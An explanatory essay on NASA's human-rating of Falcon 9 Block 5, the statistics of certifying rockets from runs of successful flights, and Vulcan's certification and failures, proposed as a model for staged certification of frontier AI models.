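# NASA's seven-flight requirement for crewed rockets as a model for certifying frontier AI in stages

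## What human-rating is and what a run of successful flights can prove

Human-rating is NASA's process for deciding that a space system is safe enough to carry people. It includes design rules, safety analysis, ground tests, test flights and a long series of reviews. For SpaceX's Falcon 9 Block 5 rocket, NASA also required seven successful flights, with no major design change, before astronauts could ride on it.

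The seven-flight requirement raises the general question of whether a count of safe uses can show that a system is fit for higher stakes. Regulators have had to answer it for airliners, driverless cars and medical devices. It now comes up for the most capable AI models, whose developers would like to move them from drafting and coding into work where an error could injure people. Arithmetic partly determines how much a count can establish, and it is less than most people expect.

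### NASA's requirements in outline

NASA sets out its general human-rating rules in directive NPR 8705.2. The current edition, *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017), requires a programme to obtain a certificate before its first crewed mission and keep it valid for the rest of the system's life. The certificate covers only defined "reference missions", so a certificate for flights to a space station does not cover flights to the Moon. The directive applies to craft that NASA itself develops. Companies own and operate the commercial rockets and capsules that now take astronauts to the International Space Station, and NASA wrote separate requirements for these into the contracts.

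NASA describes a human-rated system as one that meets the needs of the people aboard, uses their abilities, controls hazards and can bring the crew back from an emergency. NASA (2023) moved the detailed technical requirements unchanged from the directive into a separate standard. Failure tolerance comes first. The system must survive at least one failure without a catastrophic event, meaning a death, a permanent disability, or the loss of a major part of the craft that could lead to either. NASA exempts items that cannot sensibly have a spare, such as the wall of a pressure vessel, if engineers control the danger through approved safety margins.

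The rule used to be stricter. According to *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, a 2011 presentation on the history of the directive, the 1998 version called for tolerance of two faults wherever practical. By 2008 NASA had settled on a minimum of one, with more where the safety analysis called for it. Launch history had shown that the first backup improves reliability markedly and the second very little. Conditions that nobody foresaw can also make identical backups all fail at once. Software is a particular concern. NASA concedes that it is very difficult to prove that complex software has no hazardous behaviour, so it requires the crewed system to have some way of limiting the harm from such behaviour.

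The crew must be able to monitor and control the craft wherever this would prevent a catastrophe, and to override the automation when switching to manual control is safe. From the launch pad to orbit, the spacecraft must also be able to get away from a rocket that has lost thrust or control, and it must start the escape automatically when its monitoring detects an impending disaster. NASA does not let designers count this escape as failure tolerance, because the catastrophic event has already happened by the time the capsule leaves an exploding rocket.

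Test flights supply a small part of the evidence for human-rating. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024), a sister document for missions beyond low Earth orbit, lists 23 items of evidence for a certificate, three of which cover the plan, objectives and results of flight testing. Each programme decides the type and number of flights, depending partly on how mature the system is and how well NASA understands its design. The flights test hardware, software and crew together in the real environment, and they check the computer models on which the rest of the safety analysis depends.

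Most of the work of human-rating is paperwork, and a flight count, where NASA asks for one, is one item among hundreds. Under the commercial crew contracts, each company had to submit formal notices showing that it had met each requirement. The Government Accountability Office's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018), an audit for the US Congress, reported 278 such notices for SpaceX, of which 89 needed the approval of safety officials. By March 2018 NASA had approved seven of the 278 and none of the 89.

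### What gets counted

Any count requires defining the unit and deciding which system the units belong to, and the second is harder. A certificate applies to a configuration, which is the exact design, parts, software and procedures of a system at a given time. Bayt asks each programme for a plan to keep the system in its "as-certified" condition until disposal. A substantial change, or a surprise in flight that exposes a gap in the original case for certification, reopens the certificate, but the new review covers only the affected items.

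The unit counted is an exposure, meaning one use that could have failed, such as a flight, an engine hour, a mile on the road or a task for an AI system. Most counts record only whether each exposure succeeded or failed, which loses a lot of information, including anomalies. An anomaly is behaviour outside what engineers predicted, even when the mission succeeds. A rocket that reaches orbit with an overheating engine counts as a success, just like one with no problems. NASA uses "failure" for a part that cannot do its job within specified limits, while "fault" also covers undesired states that have not yet stopped anything from working.

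A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Its configuration, as customers use it, has at least four parts and is less obvious than a rocket's. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that turn an input into an output. Written instructions from the developer, and often from another company that builds a product on the model, accompany each request and steer the response. Tools let the model act, for instance by searching the web, running programs or sending messages. Serving software runs the model on the provider's computers, controls how it picks each next word, and often filters inputs and outputs. A provider can change any of these parts without changing the product's name.

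### The arithmetic of seven successes

Suppose a rocket has the same probability *p* of success on every flight, and no flight's outcome affects another's. The chance that *n* flights all succeed is then *p*ⁿ. A rocket that fails one launch in ten is too unreliable to carry people, but its chance of seven straight successes is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

To get from a record back to a reliability, the usual method is to ask which values of *p* would have made the record very surprising. A confidence level expresses how strongly a record rules out reliabilities below a stated bound. At a confidence level *C*, one rules out every *p* so low that a perfect record would have had a chance smaller than 1 − *C*. The lowest value that survives is the one for which *p*ⁿ equals 1 − *C*, which gives

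lower bound on reliability = (1 − *C*)^(1/*n*)

For seven successful flights, the lower bound on the success rate at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/7), or about 65%. The record is therefore just compatible with a rocket that fails more than one launch in three. At 50% confidence the bound rises to about 91%, but this is a low standard of proof, because a rocket with exactly that success rate would produce seven straight successes half the time. The last column of the table gives the number of flawless flights needed to put the failure rate at or below 1 in 270, a figure NASA wrote into its crew contracts.

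| Confidence level | Lower bound on reliability after 7 successes in 7 flights | Flawless flights needed to show a failure rate of 1 in 270 or better |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.6% | 187 |
| 90% | 72.0% | 621 |
| 95% | 65.2% | 808 |
| 99% | 51.8% | 1,242 |

Seven straight successes can hardly distinguish an excellent rocket from a mediocre one. A rocket that fails once in 270 launches would produce that record 97% of the time, and one that fails once in ten would produce it 48% of the time, so the record favours the better rocket by only about two to one. The bound is therefore not an estimate of the rocket's reliability, and the rocket may well be excellent.

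A 95% confidence level does not mean there is a 95% probability that the reliability exceeds 65%. That probability also depends on what one believed before the first flight. Someone who initially thought every reliability between 0 and 1 equally likely should, after seven successes, put the chance of an eighth at 8/9, or 89%. An engineer with data from thousands of seconds of engine firings and a long flight history of similar rockets would start with a much higher estimate, and seven successes would hardly change it. The rest of the human-rating file provides the evidence for that starting estimate, and it affects the result more than the seven flights do.

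Seven flights are good at catching gross mistakes. If a flaw destroys a rocket on half its flights, the chance of seven successes in a row is less than 1%. An instrumented flight also produces measurements, which the formula leaves out because it counts only successes and failures. If the measured loads and temperatures match the predictions, engineers gain trust in the models they use for conditions no test flight has reached.

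It also assumes that somebody chose in advance which flight would start the count. If a company can restart the count after each failure without repairing anything, a rocket that fails one launch in ten will reach seven straight successes after about eleven flights on average. Seven consecutive successes are therefore weak evidence unless we know how many flights came before them and what the engineers changed between flights.

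### The limit on loss of crew

In its contracts with SpaceX and Boeing, NASA capped the probability of loss of crew, meaning the death or permanent disability of one or more crew members, at 1 in 270. Showing that from flight results alone, at 95% confidence, would take 808 missions without a loss of crew. If one mission ended in a death, about 1,280 missions would be needed. When GAO reported in 2018, NASA had ordered six operational missions from each company.

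NASA therefore calculated the figure using a probabilistic safety analysis, which models the sequences of events that could kill a crew and estimates their overall probability. The result depends on the inputs. GAO found officials preparing to judge the same spacecraft against three different limits, 1 in 150, 1 in 200 and 1 in 270, with different assumptions about orbital debris and about whether to count the safety benefit of inspecting the craft in orbit. A capsule could have passed one of these assessments and failed another. According to a later GAO report, NASA documented in March 2020 that SpaceX's system met the limit in its contract.

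NASA holds that such calculated values can form only one part of the case that a system is safe and are not sufficient by themselves. According to the 2011 presentation on the directive's history, NASA still prescribes design features such as backups and escape systems because nobody can validate the reliability analysis.

The launch record is only loosely comparable with the 1 in 270 limit, because a crew can die after a perfect launch or survive a failed one by escaping in the capsule. In the programme's own analysis, debris striking the craft in orbit had the greatest effect on the loss-of-crew figure, and satellite launches don't test that risk, however many there are. The text that NASA carried over into its 2023 standard lists three catastrophic failures of crewed launch vehicles on the pad or during ascent, one involving a Space Shuttle and two involving Russian Soyuz spacecraft. Escape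 systems saved both Soyuz crews.

The crew's safety depends heavily on the escape system. If a launch fails with probability *f*, and the escape then works with probability *e*, the chance of losing the crew during ascent is *f* × (1 − *e*). At 95% confidence, seven successes leave open a value of *f* as high as about 0.35. With that value, if the escape works 99 times in 100, the chance of losing the crew during ascent is about 1 in 287, which is just inside the limit before adding the dangers of orbit and return. If the escape works 90 times in 100, the chance is about 1 in 29.

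Showing from test results alone that an escape system works 99% of the time would take 299 escapes without a failure. In its 1998 rules, NASA required an escape system with a 0.99 probability of returning the crew safely. Studies for a later project, the Orbital Space Plane, indicated that 99% was probably not achievable, and NASA removed the figure in the 2003 edition. Anyone who wants to apply the seven-flight idea to AI has to say what would do the job of the escape capsule and how often it works.

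### Four conditions behind the formula

The formula holds if the system and its operating conditions stay the same, the outcomes are independent of each other, and someone notices the failures. For rockets, the main obstacle is usually flying enough times. A popular AI model handles 808 tasks in moments, so what a run of successes can prove about it depends almost entirely on whether these conditions hold.

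Suppose that a company redesigns an engine part after the fourth of seven flights. The successes then belong to two configurations, and on a strict reading only three of them count for the rocket that will carry people. The bound at 95% confidence drops from 65% to 37%. Engineers will object, often with good reason, that most of the rocket did not change and that its record should carry over. That is a judgement about how the parts affect one another, and the formula has no place for it. (Driverless cars, whose makers replace the software again and again, call for statistics of their own.)

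Operating conditions are the mix of situations and inputs that a system meets in use, and *p* is an average over that mix. If a system fails on 1% of ordinary cases and half of difficult ones, it fails about 1.5% of the time when one case in a hundred is difficult. In a job where one case in four is difficult, the same system fails about 13% of the time. NASA guards against this problem by tying certificates to reference missions. A plan that relies on a record from low-stakes work to justify high-stakes work is exposed to it, because the harder job will rarely bring the same mix of cases.

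Trials are not independent when their outcomes share a hidden cause. If all seven rockets have valves from one good batch, their success is weak evidence about the next batch. In the extreme case, where one flight's outcome determines all the others, seven flights give no more information than one, and the 95% lower confidence bound on reliability falls to 5%. Software can come close to that extreme. A conventional program that answers an input correctly will normally do so again, so repeating the test adds almost no evidence. Likewise, a million near-identical requests to an AI model provide much less evidence than a million independent trials.

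The last condition matters because missed failures get counted as successes. If observers catch only half of the failures, seven apparent successes support a reliability of just 30% at 95% confidence, compared with 65% if they catch every failure. A rocket explosion is obvious, but NASA also requires crewed craft to detect and report faults in critical systems, and to supply health and status data that engineers can study after the mission. An AI model's failures are often harder to notice. A wrong answer that reads well is logged as a success unless somebody checks it.

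## Falcon 9 Block 5: the seven flights NASA required before crew

Falcon 9 is a two-stage rocket that burns kerosene and liquid oxygen. Nine engines drive the first stage, which can land and fly again, and a single engine pushes the second stage and its cargo into orbit. SpaceX has launched it since 2010 and kept redesigning it for the first eight years. Block 5, which first flew in May 2018, was the version meant for astronauts. SpaceX founder Elon Musk told reporters that month that it was really at least the sixth version and would be the last major one, according to *Block 5 Phone Presser*, an unofficial transcript of the call by theinternetftw.

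### Where the number seven came from

Patricia Sanders described the requirement to Congress in January 2018 as chair of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress set up in 1968 to advise NASA. A congressman asked how many launches in a stable configuration NASA should demand of SpaceX and Boeing, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's hearing record, *An Update on NASA Commercial Crew Systems Development* (2018). Sanders said she believed NASA was planning to require seven, and that the panel thought the number appropriate. She called it "not a totally random number". NASA wanted more than a few flights, but no more than SpaceX could complete in a reasonable time.

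Sanders also mentioned some statistical evidence and suggested that William Gerstenmaier, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, could explain it better. The congressman next asked Gerstenmaier about a rocket explosion, so Gerstenmaier did not explain the statistics in that exchange. Seven is the smallest number of flawless flights that supports a reliability of 90% at 50% confidence. That fits Sanders's description of a modest statistical target that a company could reach in time, but it may be a coincidence.

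The seven-flight requirement probably did not apply to every launch vehicle, although Wikipedia presents it as a general rule. NASA's general human-rating rules leave the number of test flights to each programme, and NASA does not seem to have asked for seven from Boeing, whose Starliner capsule rides on an Atlas V rocket. Main Engine Cut Off's *NASA’s Launch Vehicle “Stable Configuration” Double Standard* (2018), a blog post written the day after the hearing, accepted that seven flights made sense for SpaceX, given how often the company changed its rocket, and objected only that NASA had asked nobody else for them. To carry people, the Atlas V needed a second engine on its upper stage, an arrangement that had last flown in 2002 on an earlier Atlas. Boeing planned to put astronauts on the second flight of the new combination.

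NASA had some grounds for treating the two rockets differently. John Mulholland of Boeing told the same hearing that the Atlas V had flown 74 missions, all successful. But those flights had a different upper stage from the one that would carry the crew, and GAO reported that agreements between the U.S. and Russian governments tightly restricted access to data on the rocket's Russian main engine. Cristina Chaplain of GAO told the committee that NASA would have to decide whether the track record was enough to make up for such gaps. NASA was prepared to count the Atlas V's earlier flights despite the design change and to accept them in place of some missing data. It asked for a new count of flights for Falcon 9, so the seven-flight requirement looks like a judgement about one company's rocket.

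### How the count began

Block 5 first flew on 11 May 2018, carrying a communications satellite for Bangladesh. Klotz reports in *First Falcon 9 Block 5 Doesn’t Count For Commercial Crew Certification* that it had more than 100 upgrades. The day before the launch, a reporter asked Musk whether the flight would count as one of the seven. Musk said he believed so but "could be mistaken". The Space Review's *SpaceX’s workhorse rocket takes flight* reported the launch as the first of the seven, but NASA announced on 23 May that it did not count.

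Spaceflight Now's *New helium tank for SpaceX crew launches still waiting to fly* reported that NASA would start counting the seven flights only when Falcon 9 flew with a new set of helium tanks. At the time, SpaceX expected that to happen on Demo-1, the first flight of its Crew Dragon capsule, with nobody aboard. SpaceX's 28 consecutive successful launches since January 2017 did not count.

The early Block 5 flights, which used the old tanks, did not count toward the seven, but NASA still used them as evidence. A spokesperson, Cheryl Warner, told Spaceflight Now that they would give important insight into the rocket and contribute to its certification for crew. Engineers could still learn about the new engines and structure from these flights.

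The second-stage engine's thrust was also still to change. Musk told reporters that on the first flight the engine would run at its old thrust of 210,000 pounds, about 5% below its new rating, so that engineers could assess the extra vibration. Even with the right tanks, that flight would have tested the rocket under less thrust and vibration than later ones.

Demo-1 slipped from August 2018 to 2 March 2019. If NASA kept to its plan and started counting with that flight, Falcon 9 passed seven flights well before its first launch with astronauts on 30 May 2020, because SpaceX launched it more than a dozen times in between. Most of those launches carried satellites or cargo and would have happened anyway. NASA therefore had to do little more than wait, which is a large part of the appeal of using flight counts as evidence.

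### The helium tanks and the two failures

Falcon 9 carries bottles of high-pressure helium inside its propellant tanks. As the engines drain a tank, helium flows in to keep it pressurised. Each bottle is a composite overwrapped pressure vessel, a thin aluminium liner wrapped in carbon fibre. The design saves weight, but it immerses carbon fibre, which can burn, in liquid oxygen.

In June 2015 a strut holding one of these bottles broke a few minutes after liftoff. The second-stage oxygen tank burst, and SpaceX lost the rocket and a Dragon capsule full of supplies for the space station. According to The Space Review, the strut gave way below its rated load. SpaceX stopped using that type of strut. When flights resumed later that year, the company also switched to colder and therefore denser propellants, which improve performance.

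In September 2016 another Falcon 9 exploded on the launch pad while SpaceX was preparing to test-fire its engines, destroying a $200 million Israeli satellite. The investigators never settled on one cause. According to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2017* (2018), they identified several credible ones, all involving liquid oxygen that got trapped between a bottle's liner and its wrap and then ignited, through friction or some other mechanism. Recovered wreckage showed buckles in the liner where oxygen could have collected. SpaceX later reproduced a buckle in a test and worked out which loading conditions caused it. Its engineers thought the trapped oxygen had probably frozen solid.

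SpaceX then dealt with satellites and crews separately. For satellites, it kept the old bottle design, changed how it loaded helium to keep the bottles out of the dangerous conditions, and accepted the remaining risk. The 28 successes came after that change. For crews, SpaceX and NASA agreed that the bottle itself needed a redesign, and NASA began a test programme to learn how the new one behaved in very cold oxygen. The panel regarded this as the most critical step. SpaceNews reported that the panel advised NASA not to certify the system until engineers understood the bottles better. Gerstenmaier told Congress that NASA might never know the exact root cause of the explosion, but would use testing to find the most likely contributors and remove them.

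The fallback was a set of bottles made from Inconel, a nickel alloy, but they were heavier and might have required major changes to the structure around them. The panel also pointed out that if only NASA's missions used the metal bottles, astronauts would be flying on a unique version of Falcon 9 that launched much less often than the satellite version. The NASA version would have had little flight heritage of its own.

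A seven-flight requirement would not have caught either failure, because the version of Falcon 9 that failed in 2015 had already flown successfully 13 times and the version that exploded in 2016 had done so eight times. Seven flights with the new helium bottles could have exposed an obvious flaw, but they would have revealed little about a buckle that forms only when helium is loaded at certain temperatures and pressures, because loading crews try to avoid those conditions. Engineers can create them deliberately and repeatedly on a test bench.

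### What NASA required besides the count

The colder propellants led to a second argument, over when the crew should board. The propellants warm up if they are loaded too early, so SpaceX starts loading less than 40 minutes before liftoff. It wanted the astronauts strapped in by then, a procedure known as "load and go". Earlier American crews boarded after the tanks had been filled.

Hans Koenigsmann, who was responsible for flight reliability at SpaceX, defended load and go at the House hearing. Under this procedure, the ground crew has left, the escape system is armed and the dangerous period is as short as possible. In the conventional method, the tanks reach a steady state in which the ground crew only tops them up, but Koenigsmann pointed out that this state is not completely steady because the oxygen keeps boiling off. Mulholland of Boeing said that Space Shuttle engineers had once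 considered chilled propellants and never became comfortable with the risk. Boeing was a competitor, but outside engineers shared the worry, particularly after 2016.

A study by the NASA Engineering and Safety Center found a few previously unrecognised causes of hazards. After reading it, the safety panel decided in May 2018 that load and go could be acceptable with proper controls. NASA and SpaceX agreed to demonstrate it five times at the launch site, with the rocket in its final crew configuration, before astronauts flew. According to GAO, Demo-1 and a planned in-flight test of the escape system would supply two of the five. Counting fuellings separately from flights made sense because the 2016 rocket had exploded before any launch attempt, and a tally of launches can easily leave out such an accident.

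During development tests, engineers also found cracks in the engine's turbine, which drives its pumps. NASA told SpaceX that the cracks were an unacceptable risk for human spaceflight. SpaceX changed the design for Block 5, and the first tests produced no cracks, but NASA would not close the issue until the engine had passed a full set of qualification tests without any. SpaceX had not finished those tests by March 2018, in the middle of its run of 28 successes. The launch results alone gave no reason to suspect the turbines.

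The structure also had to be stronger. Musk told reporters that, as a rule of thumb, a satellite launcher must withstand 25% more than the worst load engineers expect in flight, and a rocket for people must withstand 40% more. Engineers have to verify the extra strength by calculation and by loading test structures on the ground, because normal flights are designed to stay below the loads that would test it.

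SpaceX had tested the escape system from the launch pad in May 2015, and the capsule pulled itself clear within a fraction of a second. A congressman asked Koenigsmann whether astronauts would have survived the two Falcon 9 failures. Koenigsmann had no doubt that they would have survived the one in 2015, when the cargo capsule separated from the disintegrating rocket in one piece. He was less certain about the 2016 failure. The congressman recalled reading that only 93 milliseconds had passed between the first sign of trouble and the explosion, and Koenigsmann agreed that the escape engines would have been racing the explosion. He thought the heat shield and structure would have protected the crew long enough, but admitted to "a little bit of guessing".

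NASA also had to approve SpaceX's formal notice for each requirement in the contract. The safety panel said certification meant that the configuration "is known and fixed" and that someone checks each vehicle against it before flight. In 2017, the panel had enough doubts to recommend that NASA demand verifiable evidence of disciplined engineering from both companies. NASA responded with more audits and design reviews and acknowledged that at least one company, which the panel did not name, needed closer surveillance.

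The panel expected both companies to miss a separate limit of 1 in 500 on the calculated risk of losing a crew during launch and re-entry combined. In March 2019, *Commercial Crew Program Status to the NASA Advisory Council* (Lueders, 2019) still listed failure to meet the loss-of-crew requirement as the programme's top safety risk. Apart from debris in orbit, parachutes contributed most to the risk of losing a crew, and launching a communications satellite does not test them. By April 2018 NASA had paid SpaceX about $34 million for extra parachute tests.

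### The capsule flew to orbit once

The seven-flight requirement applied to the rocket. Crew Dragon had no comparable requirement, although the astronauts would depend on it for far longer than the few minutes of the launch. SpaceX did have experience with the cargo version of Dragon, which had gone to orbit and back 14 times by January 2018, but the crew version added an escape system with powerful engines built into the capsule.

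Crew Dragon flew to orbit only once before it carried people, on the Demo-1 mission. The capsule launched on 2 March 2019, docked itself to the space station the next day and splashed down in the Atlantic on 8 March. It carried a dummy fitted with sensors to measure what a person would feel.

On 20 April SpaceX put the same capsule on a test stand to fire its thrusters. The twelve small thrusters worked, but an explosion destroyed the capsule as the team was activating the escape engines, before they fired. Nobody was hurt. Lueders told NASA's advisers that SpaceX would use the capsule intended for the first crew in the in-flight escape test, and would fly the first crew in the capsule intended for the first regular mission.

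On the morning of 20 April, Crew Dragon had flown once, successfully, but its escape system had a serious fault. More flights might not have revealed it, because a normal mission never uses the escape engines. The fault could have remained through seven uneventful trips to the station, until a crew needed to escape. Testers found it on the ground because they deliberately switched on the escape system.

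SpaceX carried out the in-flight escape test in January 2020. Two astronauts flew to the station on 30 May on Demo-2, a test mission, and NASA gave full certification only in November, after they had returned. NASA thus approved crewed flight in stages, first for two test astronauts and then for regular crews of four. It also limited the operating conditions. SpaceNews reported that the Demo-2 capsule could tolerate very little wind on landing, so NASA increased the number of possible landing sites off Florida from three to seven.

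### Changes after certification

Gerstenmaier told Congress in 2018 that NASA must be ready to let the design change even after certification. Musk promised only small changes to Block 5, and only with the support of NASA and other major customers. An upper-stage failure in July 2024 shows how NASA's practice of reviewing only the affected items worked for Falcon 9.

SpaceX (2023) told the Senate that it had launched successfully 270 times since its founding, including 73 times in 2023 up to that autumn. Just before Block 5's first flight, Musk had put the total at 55. Excluding launches of other versions and of the larger Falcon Heavy, Block 5 had about 200 successes and no launch failures. At 95% confidence, 200 straight successes put the failure rate below about 1 in 67. NASA's contract limited the chance of losing a mission to 1 in 55. Showing at the same confidence that a rocket meets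 that limit, from flights alone, takes 164 flights without a failure. The comparison is generous because it assumes that every small change to the rocket along the way was harmless, and because a mission includes much more than the launch.

On 11 July 2024 the second stage of a Falcon 9 carrying SpaceX's Starlink satellites failed to make its second burn. A line to a sensor had cracked and leaked liquid oxygen. Falcon 9 stayed on the ground for 15 days. SpaceX removed the sensor and changed the software to stop using the sensor's data.

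Four people were due to fly to the space station a few weeks later on the Crew-9 mission. Steve Stich, who managed the commercial crew programme, told reporters that NASA would put the change through "a rigorous certification", SpaceNews reported. SpaceX would test-fire the modified upper stage assigned to Crew-9. The programme's control board would then review the new hardware and software and approve them as part of the official design for that mission. Meanwhile, the same modification would fly on launches without people, three of which SpaceX completed almost at once.

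Stich did not ask for seven flights after the 2024 fix. The difference from 2018 is understandable, because the helium bottles were a new design for a part that had exploded for reasons nobody could fully establish, while the 2024 fix removed a part whose failure engineers could explain. Requiring seven flights again would also have been much less of a burden, since seven launches took about five months at SpaceX's 2017 pace and about four weeks at its 2023 pace. A company that launches that often can test each change on cargo flights first without delaying NASA's schedule much.

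Two more problems followed. In August a first stage crashed while trying to land on a ship, after it had completed its part of the launch. On 28 September Falcon 9 launched Crew-9. After the crew's capsule had separated and was on its way to the station, the upper stage misfired during the burn meant to bring it down from orbit. The launch was a success by the usual standard, but the misfire grounded the rocket for two weeks, apart from one mission.

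A month later, the safety panel reviewed the problems. According to SpaceNews, Kent Rominger, a former astronaut on the panel, warned that safe operation takes close attention "as hardware ages and the pace of operations increases", and that NASA and SpaceX should not take any "normal" operation for granted. None of the three problems was likely to appear in a seven-flight trial. A fault that occurs once in 200 launches has about a 3% chance of appearing in any given seven. Ageing is even harder to detect that way, because individual boosters and capsules wear out as SpaceX reuses them, even if the design is frozen. Charlie Precourt, another former astronaut on the panel, described the heavy schedule as a challenge but also "a gift in terms of data".

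## Other NASA launches: fewer flights in exchange for closer inspection

NASA also buys launches for satellites, telescopes and planetary probes. Directive NPD 8610.7D (NASA, 2008; revalidated in 2023) has a standard table of flight counts for these launches. A company can qualify a rocket with a long run of successful flights, or with a much shorter run if it lets NASA's engineers examine the design more closely.

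### Three categories of rocket and four classes of payload

NASA sorts its uncrewed payloads into classes A to D by how much risk it will accept. The class depends on cost, complexity and national importance, and on whether NASA could fly the mission again. NASA then matches each class to rockets in three risk categories. In a 2023 fact sheet, it gives the James Webb Space Telescope and Europa Clipper, a probe bound for a moon of Jupiter, as examples of class A, which may fly only on low-risk rockets. Class C payloads, such as the planet-hunting telescope TESS, and some class B payloads may also use medium-risk rockets. Class D covers cheaper missions such as TROPICS, a set of small storm-watching satellites. These may fly on high-risk rockets, which need no earlier flights.

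A new rocket can therefore gain experience on payloads whose loss would matter less to NASA. The Air Force and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, also adopted the scheme. *Coordinated Strategy Among the United States Air Force, the National Reconnaissance Office*, their 2011 agreement with NASA, reproduces NASA's routes to the two upper categories. The third column below applies the formula for a perfect record to each count.

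| Category | Successful flights needed | Lower bound on reliability at 50% confidence, if no flight failed | Inspection by the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium risk | 6 in a row | 89% | No audits or design certification review |
| Medium risk | 3, at least 2 in a row | 79% | Audits, a design certification review, independent analysis |
| Medium risk | 1 | 50% | Audits, review boards on the subsystems, full acceptance-test results, independent analysis of loads |
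| Low risk | 14 in a row | 95% | No audits or design certification review |
| Low risk | 6, at least 3 in a row | 89% | Audits, a design certification review, independent analysis |
| Low risk | 3, at least 2 in a row | 79% | Audits, review boards on the subsystems, full acceptance-test results, independent analysis, a chart of possible failure causes for the whole vehicle |

On all of these routes, the company needs a recognised quality-management system and a process for resolving anomalies, and the government evaluates how reliable the design ought to be. But a company with 14 straight successes avoids most other requirements, including factory audits. That is generous, given that Falcon 9 had twice as many straight successes while NASA was still waiting for proof that SpaceX had fixed its turbine cracks.

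### Checking the directive's arithmetic

NASA says six successes demonstrate 89% reliability and 14 demonstrate 95%, both at 50% confidence. These figures are correct, since six flights without a failure give 89.1% and 14 give 95.2%, and one fewer flight would fall short in each case. NASA required seven flights of Falcon 9, one more than the lower of these two numbers.

At 95% confidence, the same records support reliabilities of only 61% and 81%. A rocket could thus enter the low-risk category on its flight record alone, even though that record is consistent with failing almost one launch in five.

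NASA answers in the directive that the real confidence is higher than 50%, because the flights are only part of the evidence. This is reasonable up to a point, since good evidence from design and testing reduces the number of flights NASA needs.

It is harder to say how many flights closer inspection can replace. The table implies that audits, a design certification review and independent analysis can replace eight of the 14 successes, and that the deeper inspection on the three-flight route can replace 11, but it gives no calculation behind these numbers. They look like the judgement of experienced engineers, which may well be good but is less precise than the 95% figure. NASA's fact sheet nevertheless describes low-risk rockets in general as having a flight history that represents 95% demonstrated reliability, although a rocket that qualifies after three flawless flights has demonstrated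 79%.

The shorter routes also allow for failures. A rocket with six successes and one failure in seven launches can still meet the flight requirement for the low-risk category if three of the successes came in a row. The lower bound on its reliability at 50% confidence is 77%, slightly lower than for a rocket with three flights and no failures.

### Which flights belong to the same rocket

Counting flights requires a rule for when a changed rocket becomes a new one. NASA counts flights of a "common launch vehicle configuration", which the 2011 agreement defines as a unique combination of core propulsive stages. The definition excludes strap-on boosters and stages used only to escape from orbit or adjust it. A company can therefore count flights of the same rocket together, whether it has two boosters or six.

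This is convenient, since few rockets fly often enough to build a separate record for each version, but it leaves out parts that can destroy the vehicle. If each booster had a 10% chance of a nozzle failure, the chance of at least one such failure would be 19% for a launch with two boosters and 47% for a launch with six. Successes with two boosters would therefore be weak evidence of how often the six-booster version will have trouble.

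NASA learns more from each flight by requiring instruments on board. On every route to the upper two categories, the government performs a "flight margin verification", which compares the flight data with the engineers' predictions to check whether the rocket kept the margins they had calculated. The comparison can reveal anomalies even on a flight that reached orbit.

The directive does not automatically cancel a certification after a failure or an upgrade. NASA can examine what failed or changed and decide how much of the old evidence still applies. Automatic cancellation would discourage companies from fixing known faults. The drawback is that no rule forces NASA to cancel a certification when reviewers misjudge the extent of a problem.

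### Early flights are the dangerous ones

The failure rate of new rocket models declines over their first ten flights, but the formula assumes that a rocket has the same chance of success on its first flight as on its tenth. Nearly a third of new models' early launches fail, according to figures from the insurer AXA XL in GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023). People in the industry told GAO that companies improve as they gain experience with a design, although some of the decline may come from companies abandoning their worst rockets.

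These figures offer some support for the low counts. In an invented example, half of all new rockets have a serious flaw and fail 60% of the time, while the other half fail 2% of the time. The overall failure rate is 31%, close to the insurer's. Two flights expose most of the flawed rockets. Among rockets that succeed on both, only about one in seven is flawed, and the chance of failure on the third flight falls to about 10%. That is still high for a satellite that may cost a billion dollars, so inspection has to reduce the risk further.

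### Vulcan: certified after two flights

The 2011 agreement added a fourth route to the low-risk category, which requires only two consecutive successful flights. In return, the government reviews the design at every stage from the first requirements onwards and checks the finished hardware against the drawings. The Space Force, which has taken over military launches from the Air Force, still takes a similar approach. For its most critical satellites, it requires two consecutive successes and a comprehensive review of the company's data and processes, according to GAO's *National Security Space Launch* (2025). For less demanding payloads, it accepts one success and lighter checks.

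In 2016, United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, agreed with the Air Force on a plan to certify its new rocket, Vulcan. The two teams worked through 52 criteria to complete the plan, according to a March 2025 release in ULA's *News Archive*. The work included 18 reviews of subsystem designs and tests, 114 audits of hardware and software, and two flights, in January and October 2024.

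On the second of these flights, the nozzle of one of the two solid-fuel boosters disintegrated. The rest of the rocket made up for the lost thrust and reached the intended orbit, so the flight still counted as a success by the usual definition. ULA's chief executive, Tory Bruno, blamed a manufacturing defect in an internal part of the nozzle, according to Spaceflight Now's *U.S. Space Force certifies ULA’s Vulcan rocket* (2025). The Space Force certified Vulcan in March 2025, and the following month ULA won a $5.4 billion contract for 19 launches of critical military payloads.

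Vulcan's third flight, in August 2025, went as planned. On the fourth, in February 2026, another nozzle failed less than 30 seconds after liftoff, on one of the four boosters. The military satellites again reached their orbit, but the Space Force stopped using Vulcan while it investigated. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Colonel Eric Zarybinsky, who was in charge of buying launches for the Space Force, was soon looking for other ways to launch satellites.

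The investigators found "several potential contributors" to the failure but no single cause, according to Spaceflight Now's *United Launch Alliance announces mid-November return to flight for Vulcan rocket* (2026). ULA changed the nozzle's design and manufacture. It decided to fly the new version while tests continued, arguing that the flight would supply valuable data. The rocket would carry 40 internet satellites for Amazon. Its six-booster configuration and its upper stage, adapted for low orbits, would both be flying for the first time.

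The Vulcan rocket launched on 15 November 2026 and failed. The solid boosters seem to have worked normally with their new nozzles, but the first stage produced too little thrust from just after liftoff, according to ULA's *Vulcan Leo 1 updates* (2026). The upper stage then started too low and too slow to reach orbit. A preliminary review traced the lack of thrust to too little fuel reaching the main engines and found no fault in the engines themselves, according to Xinhua's *Preliminary review points to inadequate fuel supply in Vulcan rocket launch anomaly* (2026). Investigators were still looking for the root cause on 18 November, according to Wall's *ULA traces Vulcan Centaur rocket failure to 'inadequate fuel supply'* (2026).

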